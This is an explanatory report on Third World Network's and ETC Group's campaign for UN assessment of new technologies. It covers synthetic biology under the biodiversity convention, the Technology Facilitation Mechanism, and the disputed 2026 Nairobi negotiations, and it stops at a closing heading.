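# Third World Network's campaign for UN assessment of new technologies

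## What is technology assessment, and why does Third World Network want the UN to do it?

Third World Network (TWN), a research and advocacy organisation in Penang, Malaysia, wants the United Nations to assess new technologies before they spread. Technology assessment examines whether a technology works, how it may affect ecosystems and livelihoods, and who gains or loses by it. TWN presses for it chiefly under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the 1992 treaty on conserving biodiversity, using it sustainably and sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Its main subject there is synthetic biology, the design or redesign of genes, organisms and biological systems. The wider campaign, in which TWN often works with the research collective ETC Group, also covers the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism, created in 2015, and the debate on artificial intelligence.

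### The two organisations

Third World Network began in November 1984, at the closing session of a conference in Penang on "The Third World: Development or Crisis?", organised by the Consumers' Association of Penang. More than a hundred people from 21 countries attended. TWN has its international secretariat in Penang, regional secretariats in Montevideo and Accra, and offices in Kuala Lumpur, Geneva and Delhi. It researches economic, health and environmental issues, publishes magazines and a daily bulletin, and takes part in intergovernmental meetings. *Horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment* (2024), a TWN briefing for delegates to that year's CBD conference, proposes changes to numbered paragraphs of a draft decision.

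ETC Group traces its origin to a conversation about seeds in 1977. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names Pat Mooney, now retired, as a co-founder. The group was called RAFI until 2001, when it became the Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration. By then it had moved from seeds and patents into biotechnology and nanotechnology. It says its 1990s campaign against "Terminator" seeds, which grow into plants with sterile seed, brought about a UN moratorium. ETC Group's *About ETC* lists only nine staff. The group's politics are more openly anti-corporate than TWN's, and it wants participatory assessments at every level of government, down to the village. It also holds assessments itself, and ETC Group's *Technology Assessment* lists community assessments in districts of Zambia and counties of Kenya in October and November 2026.

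TWN and ETC Group speak at the same events and circulate each other's work, but each also speaks in its own name. In the webinar that accompanies the CBD Alliance's *Technology under Peoples' control* (2022), Lim Li Ching of TWN spoke about assessment as a struggle within the CBD, and Tom Wakeford of ETC Group spoke about participatory methods. That November, TWN sent its readers a briefing by ETC Group and Friends of the Earth, *Bringing horizon scanning, technology assessment and monitoring into the future work* (2022). In 2019, ETC Group staff told a UN forum in New York that the UN urgently needed a mechanism to evaluate new technologies (*Tech assessments building global momentum*, 2019).

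### What the terms mean

The UN's trade and development body offers a fairly neutral account of the central idea. In UNCTAD's *Technology assessment in developing countries* (2025), technology assessment is interdisciplinary research into the possible and probable consequences of a technology, benefits as well as side effects, and its purpose is to inform decisions. It works best early, before a technology has arrived or spread in a country. Once the technology is commonplace, UNCTAD thinks an ordinary impact assessment fits better. Most of the practice comes from Europe and North America, and UNCTAD admits that sub-Saharan Africa, and most developing countries, have little experience of it. (One of the seven outside reviewers of the method was Neth Daño, who has represented ETC Group at UN meetings, so the campaigners are not strangers to the UN's own specialists.)

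Risk assessment is narrower, estimating the likelihood and severity of particular harms from one product or organism. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an agreement under the CBD, sets the international rules for genetically engineered organisms, which the CBD calls living modified organisms. Regulators apply these rules case by case.

Horizon scanning, which comes before either, is a regular search for technical developments that may soon matter, done to choose what to assess. ETC Group's *Protecting a Legacy of Precaution* (2022), the briefing written with Friends of the Earth, mentions expert bodies, market analysis, questionnaires and scenario-building as ways of doing it.

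Under the precautionary approach, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. A 2026 draft decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity takes the term's meaning from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures, so it does not require governments to stop everything whose effects they cannot predict. TWN sees scanning and assessment as the way to put the approach into practice, since a government can hardly take precautions against something it has not noticed.

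### One insect, two kinds of assessment

An invented example shows how the two kinds of assessment differ. Suppose a company takes a moth whose caterpillars eat cabbages and engineers males with a gene that kills their daughters before they mature. If the company releases enough of these males season after season, the pest population should shrink.

A risk assessor starts from the organism and the place of release:

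- Can the gene pass into other species, or last longer in wild moths than the designers expect?
- Will the released moths cross a border or turn out more invasive than the wild ones?
- Does the modification harm birds or spiders that eat the moths?
- If the pest vanishes, does a predator starve, or does a worse pest move into the gap?

For each harm the assessor estimates likelihood and severity, then asks whether management can keep the risk acceptable. Third World Network wants this done. It also wants a wider assessment that covers cumulative effects, the truth of claimed benefits, and social, ethical and cultural questions. For the moth, that would add something like this:

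- Does it cut crop losses on working farms, for how many seasons, and has anyone but the company measured it?
- Does it suit local growers, who may have several pests to deal with?
- Would natural predators or crop rotation do the job more cheaply?
- What happens to a smallholder's income if the releases fail?
- Do the insect or the land carry a cultural meaning that a biologist would not record?
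- Have the people living there consented, and can one village refuse when the next one agrees?
- Who owns the patent, sets the price and pays for any damage?

The moth could pass the risk assessment as harmless and still be useless to its buyers. TWN's favourite real example is roughly similar. It says smallholders in India and Burkina Faso grew Bt crops, which are engineered to make their own insecticide, and suffered when the technology failed. According to TWN, social scientists, civil society and farmers' organisations documented most of these failures, partly outside peer-reviewed journals. Assessors therefore have reason to read more than peer-reviewed papers, and to check the additional evidence with some care. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), by staff of the chemical and seed company BASF, cites studies of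 commercial engineered crops to argue the opposite, that existing regulation has dealt adequately with any risks.

The two lists also overlap more than the example suggests, since food webs and invasiveness belong in both. One comment in the CBD Secretariat's *Synthesis of peer review comments on the outcomes and methodology* (2024), a summary of responses to the convention's first round of broad assessment, was that insects like this moth may already fall under the Cartagena Protocol, so a second study could duplicate the first. TWN's answer is that broad assessment should complement risk assessment, not repeat it. That seems right for efficacy, consent and ownership, but avoiding repetition on ecology would take some coordination.

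### TWN's argument

TWN believes rich countries owe developing countries technology transfer, meaning both technologies and the knowledge to use them. *The post-2020 global biodiversity framework* (Lim and Lim, 2021), a TWN paper, points out that under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), how far developing countries implement it depends on developed countries providing finance and technology, and complains that they have not done so. *Technology Transfer to Support Just Transitions Towards Sustainable Development in Developing Countries* (Yu, 2024), which TWN published, argues that companies in developed countries own most of the climate technology developing countries need, and that without access to it poorer economies risk locking themselves into fossil fuels. Yu wants transfer to include the skills to operate, adapt and eventually reinvent the equipment.

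But a country that receives a technology may be unable to judge it. UNCTAD distinguishes "know-how", enough knowledge to run and maintain a machine, from "know-why", an understanding of the science behind it. Most low- and lower-middle-income countries acquire know-how with their imports but much less know-why. *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (July 2026), a briefing that is Third World Network's fullest recent statement of its position, warns that countries unable to assess synthetic biology may be left with the clean-up, the liability and the cost of failure. TWN fears "technology dumping", the offloading of risky, unsuitable or ineffective products on countries poorly placed to refuse them.

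The information that does reach them often comes from the seller. TWN's example is a list of seven current benefits of synthetic biology that a CBD expert group compiled in 2026, though some of the group's members disputed it. According to TWN, some of the seven do not exist yet, such as cultured meat made directly from animal cells with synthetic biology, and others are not in production, such as semi-artificial artemisinin, a malaria drug. The case for microbes that turn factory emissions into ethanol rests on a few short-term publications by the developers. TWN therefore wants standards of evidence under which press releases, media articles and early-stage research would not be enough to prove a benefit. This is the strongest part of the briefing because a reader can check it item by item. It shows that the benefits are mostly unproven, though they could still arrive later.

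TWN therefore concludes that applications should undergo "robust technology assessment prior to any deployment". It wants the assessors to come from several disciplines and to include indigenous peoples and local communities, women and youth, and it wants the work to respect communities' free, prior and informed consent. The assessment should also be independent, by which TWN mainly means free of profit motives. The CBD already has a procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest among members of its expert groups, and in its July briefing TWN asks for it to be extended to consultants. TWN objects to the background study for the 2026 expert group because, it says, the entities the convention selected to write it exist to promote the business interests of the companies they represent.

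It is hard to say how much the extension would change. The report of that expert group's meeting, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026), says that one expert disclosed under the procedure that they were an inventor on an active patent for gene drive technology. The Secretariat decided that none of the experts' disclosures prevented anyone from taking part objectively. The procedure therefore has experts disclose their interests and an official review them, but it does not automatically exclude anyone.

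TWN says least about the last step in its argument, why the UN should do the assessing, but the reasons are not hard to piece together. A shared horizon scan spares each government from building its own, and engineered organisms cross borders. UNCTAD adds that national rules can usually do little to stop a multinational company from, say, automating the harvest in a host country. But a UN body cannot decide whether the moth suits one particular valley. TWN accepts this and says that judgements of safety and suitability need locally relevant expertise, so it asks for national capacity alongside the international process.

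Third World Network tries to reconcile technology transfer with prior assessment by arguing that rich countries should also hand over the ability to assess, and that a country can join in research without committing itself to release the results. This approach works best for unproven products. Yu's paper is largely about existing, commercially proven low-carbon equipment, and requiring a new assessment of every solar panel would hinder the transfer that Yu wants. Horizon scanning is therefore more than a preliminary step, because someone has to choose which technologies deserve a full study.

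### Objections

The oldest objection to technology assessment is that nobody can foresee a technology's effects in time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the classic version, made in 1980 by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. While a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences"; by the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Assessment before deployment takes place in the first of these periods, when too little is known. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control becomes harder later because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

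Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that society can later correct. An assessor who follows this advice can often ask how hard a mistake would be to undo, instead of trying to predict everything. If the invented moth disappoints, the company can stop the releases and the gene should fade from the wild population. Stopping releases would not get rid of a gene drive, which biases inheritance so that a gene spreads by itself. ETC Group and Friends of the Earth concede that accurate prediction may be impossible, so they ask for monitoring after release. Their concession is a problem for TWN's position, because if some effects appear only in use, no prior assessment can be complete. Somebody must then decide how much uncertainty to tolerate before the first release, and TWN sets no such threshold in its 2024 or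 2026 briefing.

Others object that precaution itself does harm. The legal scholar Noah Sachs reports that Cass Sunstein and others reject the strong form of the principle as "paralyzing, inflexible, and extreme". They reason that regulation creates risks too, so a rule against every serious risk would forbid the regulation along with the technology. In the CBD's own field, the BASF review criticizes a "near-exclusive focus on precaution" and says that anti-biotechnology activism helped restrict efforts to get the technology adopted. BASF has a commercial interest in the outcome, though that does not make its staff wrong. But their review does not cover the harm to innovation and food security, so they assert that delay does harm without measuring it.

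Sachs replies that the strong principle makes those who create a risk responsible for researching and justifying it, but doesn't demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. TWN's position is close to this, and it also argues that hype diverts scarce money from local or already proven alternatives. But TWN counts only what a country loses by backing a product that fails, not what farmers or patients lose while a good product is delayed. A serious assessment would have to quantify both. If the moth worked, each year of study would mean another year of damaged cabbages and insecticide spraying.

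Another worry is that broad assessment could become a political veto, because opponents of a technology can easily turn a question as open as "is this suitable?" against it. Critics of the CBD's first assessments did not use the word "veto", but their complaints in the CBD Secretariat's synthesis suggest a similar concern. Several submissions described the results as tilted towards negative impacts. Some called possible effects of gene drives too hypothetical, or said that the efficacy of gene drives was outside the treaty's scope. Three governments and five organisations welcomed the outcomes as a comprehensive overview. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress until Congress defunded it in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, critics accused the office of bias, lateness and duplicating the work of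 other agencies. It faced these charges even though it could only advise and had no veto.

UNCTAD would say that technology assessment informs a decision but leaves it to governments, and TWN also speaks of sovereign, national decisions. Yet TWN calls assessment a "prerequisite", and if nothing may go ahead until a study is finished, whoever sets the study's scope and pace has real power over the result. Conflict-of-interest rules help only partly, because TWN describes only commercial bias, and an assessor with a settled objection to genetic engineering could bias a report just as much. An agreed method, applied evenly, would be a better safeguard. In *CBD*, an August report for TWN, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) want a method that tests the evidence for claimed harms as well as claimed benefits, but they do not propose a time limit.

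## Did the Technology Facilitation Mechanism become an assessor of new technologies?

The Technology Facilitation Mechanism (TFM) did not become an assessor of new technologies. It gives diplomats, scientists, companies and campaigners a place to discuss them, but none of its four parts has the job or the budget to assess one. ETC Group had asked for a UN body that would. Most governments were arguing instead about how to get technology to poorer countries, and TWN mainly reported on that argument from the developing countries' side.

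### ETC Group's proposal and the Rio+20 text

ETC Group made its proposal before Rio+20, the UN sustainable development conference of June 2012. ETC Group's *The Case for Technology Assessment* likens transferring technology without assessing it to acquiring an air fleet and its pilots but no airports or air-traffic controllers. It offered governments a choice of designs:

- a UN Office of Technology Assessment, possibly under the General Assembly, to report on risks, opportunities and alternatives
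- a smaller unit within the UN Environment Programme or the UN's sustainable development commission
- a High Commissioner for Future Generations, if governments created one, with horizon scanning as part of the job
- a treaty, the International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies, with a governing body, a scientific panel and working groups on particular technologies.

ETC Group wanted each assessment finished before the technology was released. But even under the treaty, the governing body would only have advised governments, which made the proposal closer to an early-warning office than to a regulator.

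The group also argued that the UN had once had something similar. It said that in 1993 the UN closed its Centre on Transnational Corporations, which advised developing countries on technology deals, and moved its science and technology centre to Geneva with minimal staff and almost no budget. According to ETC Group's *UN moves towards a technology early listening system* (2015), the 2012 proposal had the backing of the G77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, and a few rich countries such as Sweden and Norway.

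In paragraph 273 of the Rio+20 outcome document, governments asked UN agencies to "identify options for a facilitation mechanism" that would spread clean technologies, partly by "assessing technology needs of developing countries". In paragraph 275 they recognized the importance of "strengthening international, regional and national capacities in research and technology assessment", because new technologies may have unintended effects on biodiversity and health.

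The difference between the paragraphs mattered later because governments attached only the needs assessment to the future mechanism. A needs assessment identifies the equipment or skills a country lacks, without examining what effects the equipment will have. ETC Group called the summit's language on technology assessment surprisingly strong. The text does name the dangers, but it doesn't assign anyone a task or set a deadline.

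### How assessment dropped out of the negotiations

For a while, the mechanism might still have included assessment. In September 2012 the UN Secretary-General listed an international network of technology assessment centres among the mechanism's proposed components. Workshops followed in 2013, and four one-day "structured dialogues" took place between April and July 2014. During those dialogues, the UN's liaison service for non-governmental organisations (UN-NGLS) wrote a *Background Note* arguing that the mechanism should include assessment that was independent of a technology's promoters and investors.

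ETC Group's Silvia Ribeiro made the same point at the last dialogue. She asked in *Statement by ETC Group* for "assessment of technology in itself" by an independent multilateral body, and noted that Iran and Palau had raised it in the same session.

The 2 June 2014 draft of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's goals for 2030, included a target on building developing countries' capacity for technology assessment. UN-NGLS found that the reference was gone by 19 July. That September, the General Assembly agreed only to continue consultations, according to IISD (2014), a sustainable development institute. Brazil and Switzerland, which had moderated the dialogues, recommended an online platform, better coordination within the UN, and an analysis of needs and gaps.

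Rich countries resisted the mechanism, but they were not solely responsible for this outcome. Sengupta (2015), in *Will “the wall” be broken?*, a TWN report on the April 2015 talks, describes their fear that a mechanism would weaken intellectual property rights. The United States said there was still no consensus for having one at all. But the G77 and China defined the mechanism's core function as the development, transfer and dissemination of technologies. The bloc said it had not come to discuss "broader systemic or regulatory issues", which it wanted to leave to separate talks on development finance. Assessment was probably easy to leave out while the mechanism's existence was in doubt.

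Governments agreed on the Technology Facilitation Mechanism in July 2015, at the UN's financing conference in Addis Ababa. Neth Daño, who represented ETC Group there, later said that developing countries had wanted a dedicated institution. Developed countries answered that existing UN agencies already dealt with science and technology, and the World Trade Organization with intellectual property. They settled on a mechanism to coordinate what already existed, with a mandate that Daño calls "deliberately nebulous" in *Can the Technology Facilitation Mechanism help deliver the SDGs*.

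ETC Group names Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom as the leading opponents, and credits Brazil and France with brokering the result. It says the opponents feared having to pay for technology transfer and disliked the idea of a UN forum scrutinising new technologies. Montes (2016), of the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, considers the TFM one of only two important outcomes of a conference that produced no new commitments.

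ETC Group welcomed the deal as opening the way to an early-warning system. Daño was more cautious on the day, when she said she expected too little money and warned against letting the mechanism become a marketplace where companies sell technology to developing countries.

### TWN's part

TWN followed these negotiations closely, but as a publisher. Its report from Rio, *Tough fight over means of implementation*, is about finance, intellectual property and the terms of transfer, and describes the future mechanism as a way to deliver technology to developing countries. Sengupta (2015), in *Addis Ababa Action Agenda on financing for development adopted amidst wide disappointment*, cites unnamed experts who saw the TFM as one of the conference's few positives. The article mistakenly calls it the "Technology Transfer Mechanism", a name that describes fairly well what TWN hoped to get from it.

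TWN's magazine, Third World Resurgence, ran the same report again in its August 2015 issue, *The Third International Conference on Financing for Development* (2015). The issue's five cover articles were about development finance, foreign investment and tax, and none was devoted to technology assessment. TWN sympathetically covered the developing countries' demand for a mechanism, but the specific demand that the mechanism should assess technologies came from ETC Group.

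### How the mechanism works

The *inter-agency task team* had 29 UN bodies as members by February 2016. It coordinates their work on science and technology, helps prepare the annual forum, and supports countries that want to write "roadmaps", plans for using science and technology to reach the SDGs. One of its subgroups circulates information on emerging technologies and their effects, which is useful but much less than investigating a product. The mechanism was short of money from the start. *Technology and SDGs* (2016), published by Global Policy Watch, a civil society monitor of the UN, reports that the General Assembly's budget committee approved half of what the UN had requested. Kenya's ambassador objected to leaving the mechanism to "pro bono offers of charity".

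The Secretary-General appoints the *10-Member Group* from civil society, business and science. Its members advise, and they help the task team with the forum and the platform. Daño served on it in 2016 and 2017, so her later criticism is partly that of an insider.

The *STI Forum* (for science, technology and innovation) is the mechanism's most visible part. It meets for two days a year, and its co-chairs, one diplomat from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary for the UN's annual review of the SDGs. The 2023 summary includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the co-chairs or of governments (United Nations, 2023). Civil society groups can attend, but Daño says they come at their own expense and in small numbers.

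The online platform was supposed to map existing technology initiatives and match those who need a technology with those who have one. The "independent technology assessment" that the task team planned in 2016 concerned the design of this website, and officials were looking for firms to do the work free of charge.

A government worried about the engineered moth described earlier could have its delegate raise the matter at the forum, and the co-chairs might mention it in a sentence of their summary. Nobody would then consult the farmers or check whether the moth reduced crop losses.

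The TFM came closest to an assessment brief in two General Assembly resolutions on rapid technological change and the SDGs, 72/242 in 2017 and 73/17 in 2018. Mexico and other developing countries sponsored the first, which requested a report from the TFM, and the second repeated the request. The TFM therefore had a reason to analyse the effects of technology, including harmful ones. But the resolutions concerned technological change as a whole, so the work could inform a government's thinking without determining whether it should accept a particular technology.

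### What the record shows

In 2019 Daño concluded that the TFM had a vague mandate and no dedicated funding, and that the UN was leaving it out of other technology initiatives. The Secretary-General had set up a panel on digital cooperation and a task force on digital finance, and UN officials had invited a robot called Sophia to speak at a meeting on technological change. Daño wanted the TFM to bring these initiatives together and become a place for horizon scanning, early warning and technology assessment. She called this the TFM's "aspiration", although ETC Group had held it much more than the governments that negotiated the mechanism.

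Three years later, ETC Group was still asking for technology assessment. Its written contribution to the 2022 forum, *Inclusive and deliberative forms of TA as a counterweight to corporate dominance* (Wakeford, 2022), called for public forums early in a technology's development, where participants could also propose other solutions to the problem it is supposed to solve. Wakeford points out that genetic engineering has not ended hunger or cut the use of toxic chemicals, although its promoters promised in the 1990s that it would. This counts against their forecast, but it doesn't show that public deliberation would have produced a better one.

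The best official check on both is UN 10-Member Group's *Inputs on STI to Preparatory Process for the 4th UN Conference* (2024), which draws together the findings of the forums from 2016 to 2024. The group is part of the mechanism and has an interest in making it look worthwhile. It describes the TFM as a key platform within the UN, reports progress in analysing the effects of new technologies, and calls the pilot programme on roadmaps a success. But it also supports Daño's point about money, reporting that the task team faces "funding challenges" and that the group itself needs more support. It says the online platform, which had yet to take off when Daño wrote, works "at least in a limited form".

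The 10-Member Group's review recommends independent and comprehensive studies of frontier technologies to close gaps in knowledge, which suggests that the TFM had not been supplying them. One of the group's own proposals is to track and assess applications that combine AI with biotechnology, especially in farming.

The review gives less support to Wakeford's public forums. It favours involving marginalised groups in decisions, but its practical plans for the STI Forum include open calls for innovations, matchmaking, and introductions to early-stage funders. Daño's marketplace now partly exists. It may well help an inventor with a good water filter, and a mechanism meant to spread technology can reasonably offer it, but it doesn't assess technologies.

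### The route through Geneva

Another part of the UN has meanwhile taken up technology assessment in Geneva, where ETC Group thought the UN had sent it to wither. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body that meets there with UNCTAD as its secretariat, made technology foresight and assessment a priority theme for 2024–2025. The background report for its April 2025 session, the UN Secretary-General's *Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development* (2025), distinguishes the two by how far ahead they look. Assessment usually covers a particular technology over the next three to five years, while foresight explores whole fields over decades and uses horizon scanning as one of its tools.

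The report also sets out how an assessment typically runs:

1. The team settles which technology to study, by what criteria, and why anyone needs it.
2. It maps how far the technology has developed and spread, and who uses it.
3. It traces likely consequences beyond those criteria, including unintended ones and people's reactions to the change.
4. It compares the effects, then weighs the costs, benefits and risks of different actions, including doing nothing.
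5. It makes recommendations, publishes them, and later checks whether they influenced policy.

UNCTAD has adapted methods from developed countries into a seven-step version for developing ones. It has been piloting this version on renewable energy in three African countries, with attention to stakeholder participation and to the effects on women, young people and marginalised groups. In the UNCTAD study *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development*, Plekhanov and Lim (2025) stress that such a systematic method is very different from relying on an individual expert's intuition.

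This helps the campaign a good deal. An official UN method now covers much of what TWN and ETC Group want assessors to ask, and the Secretary-General's report recommends that assessments be free from bias and actively involve marginalised communities. The General Assembly has encouraged "inclusive national, regional and international" exercises, so a government that wants to assess a technology can no longer be told that activists invented the idea.

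But the Geneva route leaves each government to run its own assessment, and the Secretary-General's report describes several obstacles. Many countries lack trained staff, research papers cost too much, outside agendas often set the priorities, and policymakers may ignore the results. The report concludes that national efforts alone are insufficient, and suggests common standards, technical assistance and funding. It does not propose a UN body to carry out assessments for all countries, or recommend that governments hold back a technology until someone has studied it.

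The pilots are also an incomplete test because they focus on renewable energy. A country can study solar equipment at its own pace and decide whether to buy it. It has less say over the engineered organisms that the campaigners want assessed under the biodiversity convention, because those can cross borders.

Civil society groups have not accepted national assessment as a substitute either. In June 2025 more than a thousand representatives met in Seville before the UN's next financing conference. In their declaration, the FfD4 Civil Society Forum (2025) demanded an intergovernmental Global Technology Assessment Mechanism that would assess technologies before and during their development and deployment. It also complained that governments had made no commitment to participatory UN governance of technology. TWN works within the wider coalition, and in February 2025 one speaker addressed delegates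 on reform of the financial system for both the Civil Society Financing for Development Mechanism and Third World Network (2025). However, the forum made the demand for an assessment mechanism collectively.

The declaration's section on technology does not mention the TFM, which ETC Group had welcomed as a breakthrough ten years earlier. The section also does not specify who would fund the new mechanism.

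## What has assessment under the biodiversity convention achieved, and why is it contested?

Governments went further under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) than they did with the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. In 2018 they agreed that new developments in synthetic biology needed regular assessment. They ran one full round of it between 2022 and 2024, then gave part of the work to a smaller expert group. The experts have chosen topics and listed possible benefits and risks, but they have not approved or rejected any product, and governments are free to ignore their findings. Each mandate has lasted only until the next major conference, and some governments would like the work to end.

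### From an agreed need to a working process

The member states of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), called Parties, make decisions at the Conference of the Parties (COP), which normally meets every two years. In 2010, according to the CBD, they invited information on synthetic biology under a procedure for new and emerging issues. Two years later they noted a need to consider the effects of the "components, organisms and products" resulting from synthetic biology. That phrase covers non-living things, such as a purified protein, which matters for the later argument about duplication.

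In decision 14/19 of 2018, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that "broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessing" was needed to review new information on positive and negative impacts. In a separate provision on gene drives, the decision called on governments to consider releasing them only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with measures to manage the risks and, where appropriate, the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities affected. The Parties therefore wanted regulators to assess individual organisms in addition to the monitoring of the field as a whole.

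Setting up the second task took four more years, partly because the pandemic delayed the next COP. It met in Montreal in December 2022, where governments also adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of 23 targets for 2030. Three days before the meeting closed, a working group's chair put forward the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2022). This text became decision 15/31, which established the process for one period between COPs.

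The process began with governments and organisations reporting new developments and specialists discussing them in an online forum. The secretariat then compiled and synthesised the material. A multidisciplinary expert group assessed it and reported to the convention's scientific advisory body, which drafts recommendations for the COP. Governments therefore negotiated everything after the experts' report, and the process did not oblige them to act on the findings.

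From the developments that this search turned up, the expert group picked five topics for closer study:

- the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning in synthetic biology
- gene drives against disease-carrying animals and invasive species
- self-limiting insects, of which the invented cabbage moth is an example
- vaccines for wildlife that spread from one animal to another by themselves
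- the unequal participation of developing countries in the field.

The list is uneven. Companies had already released self-limiting mosquitoes commercially, but nobody had released a gene drive in the wild, so the experts had field results for the mosquitoes and mostly laboratory work and models for gene drives. The list also includes unequal participation, which isn't a technology but is close to TWN's main concern.

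The unevenness helps to explain the peer reviewers' complaints described earlier. A common standard of evidence could address the complaints about hypothetical effects and a tilt towards harm, since the experts would have to grade speculative harms and speculative benefits in the same way. It would not resolve the objection that efficacy is outside the convention's remit. Whether assessments under the CBD should cover efficacy is a political question that governments have never settled.

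### What the Parties kept and dropped in Cali

At COP16 in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, the Parties had to decide whether to renew the process. They adopted decision 16/21, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), which reaffirms the precautionary approach in its opening lines and recalls both earlier decisions but does not explicitly continue the process from 2022. According to Third World Network, there were concerted efforts in Cali to "de-establish" that process, and assessment continued only on a reduced scale, through a new expert group.

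The main loss was regular scanning of the field. A standing process would have done this in every cycle and picked new topics as they appeared, whereas a temporary group answers the questions in its mandate and then dissolves. The new group's mandate also gave more prominence to benefits. The experts had to identify current and potential benefits, and then the potential positive and negative impacts of the most recent developments, so both tasks covered benefits.

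The Parties also decided in Cali to develop a thematic action plan on capacity-building, technology transfer and knowledge-sharing in synthetic biology. TWN has campaigned for technology transfer for decades, so it could hardly object to the plan in principle. It asked instead that the plan include the capacity, technology and knowledge countries need for assessment.

TWN called the outcome hollow, which is fair about horizon scanning but too harsh on the decision as a whole. The experts still had a mandate to look for negative impacts, and many developing countries wanted the action plan. When the scientific body discussed the draft plan in 2026, the African Group asked for it to go ahead and be funded.

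### One expert report, two readings

The new group met in May 2026 and had trouble with its brief almost immediately. Its members reported to the Convention on Biological Diversity that it was hard to analyse "the most recent technological developments" when it was unclear which applications counted. Without a clear scope, the group will struggle to produce complete lists, so critics on both sides have some reason to treat them as provisional.

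The experts listed current and potential benefits in separate annexes. As described earlier, TWN and some of the group's members dispute parts of the list of current benefits. Sirinathsinghji and Lim call the report a "stark reality check" because they say demonstrable benefits to biodiversity are sorely lacking and the potential risks are wide-ranging. They also report that the group saw a need for a more robust and precautionary assessment process and wanted the action plan to cover biosecurity, liability for damage, public-sector research and countries' control over their own data.

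Supporters of the technology use the same annexes to support their case. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), a position paper for the July talks, cites the current and potential benefits the experts listed to argue that innovation is essential to addressing the biodiversity crisis. TWN and the network disagree less than they appear to, because TWN is mostly talking about what synthetic biology has already done for nature, while the network includes what it might do. Listing potential benefits and risks doesn't show how likely they are, and the experts would have needed an agreed way of weighing evidence to judge that.

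The group named five priorities for further work, and only artificial intelligence clearly carries over from the earlier five. The others were:

- bioremediation, the use of organisms to clean up pollution, and related uses involving water
- artificial cells, synthetic genomes and artificial biochemical pathways
- applications for conservation
- microbiome engineering, which alters the communities of microbes in places such as soil or an animal's gut.

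### The talks in Nairobi

Governments discussed the report in Nairobi, at meetings of the scientific body (27 July to 1 August) and the implementation body (3 to 12 August). The secretariat's paper for the scientific body, *Synthetic biology* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), contained the draft action plan and a proposal for another expert group to assess the five priorities. The plan had already been peer reviewed. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *CBD Invites Peer Review of Draft Thematic Action Plan on Synthetic Biology*, the secretariat invited governments, indigenous peoples, local communities, and women's and youth organisations to take part.

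In its July briefing before the negotiations, Third World Network (TWN) asked delegates to focus the action plan on assessment, governance and regulation, especially for developing countries. The negotiations moved some way in that direction. Sirinathsinghji and Lim report that delegates tried to strengthen the parts on assessment and monitoring, and removed some elements meant to scale up commercial use. Several governments had their own biosafety concerns, so TWN's briefing may have helped them with wording without changing their minds.

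Delegates disagreed more over the new expert group. By TWN's account, Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania explicitly supported it in the opening debate, and it had broad support in 14 written statements, including those of the European Union, Japan, Mexico, Peru and Switzerland. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Those three countries, along with Australia and New Zealand, had proposed in writing to end the process altogether.

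Germany and Cuba were on one side and Zimbabwe and Australia on the other, so the division was not the one between rich and poor countries that shaped the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. One developing country wanted to block the action plan, although the plan exists largely to benefit developing countries. TWN usually presents assessment as something the global South needs to defend itself, but several Southern governments evidently see it as a burden.

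Five governments can hold up a much larger group because the COP works by consensus, having never agreed a rule for voting on matters of substance. When delegates cannot agree on wording, they put it in square brackets and leave it for the next meeting. The scientific body sent synthetic biology to a contact group, a separate forum for negotiating disputed text. The contact group met three times on the action plan and once on the decision, and left much of the text in brackets.

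The proposal for a new expert group was entirely in brackets, and so was each of its tasks:

1. Develop and apply a transparent, structured and scientifically robust method for assessing positive and negative impacts.
2. Use it on a shorter list of topics. The options were artificial intelligence and computational biology, conservation applications, a more general wording, or a single subject that governments would name later.
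3. Review the horizon-scanning method of the earlier multidisciplinary group, with a view to using it again.

A reference to social, cultural, religious and ethical considerations was also in brackets. The opponents proposed an alternative paragraph in which governments would note the past work and declare that continuing an expert group was "not necessary" for now.

The official text supports TWN's description. In the draft decision from the Convention on Biological Diversity, delegates had not settled whether the COP should adopt the action plan or only take note of it, which would acknowledge the plan without endorsing it. They also disagreed about whether to call the plan voluntary and whether to recognise any need for regular horizon scanning, although governments had agreed on that need eight years earlier. They agreed to express appreciation for the May report.

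Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes, also reported these disputes. Its *CBD SBSTTA-28* describes continuing disagreement over precaution, horizon scanning and governance. The Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *Parties recognize the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026), instead lists synthetic biology among the issues on which Parties had found "widespread consensus", which is hard to reconcile with the secretariat's own published draft. TWN is an advocate, but its account is more reliable here because Target Malaria, an opponent, and the official text both support it. Its list of which country said what is less certain because it rests on TWN's own reporting.

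### Yerevan

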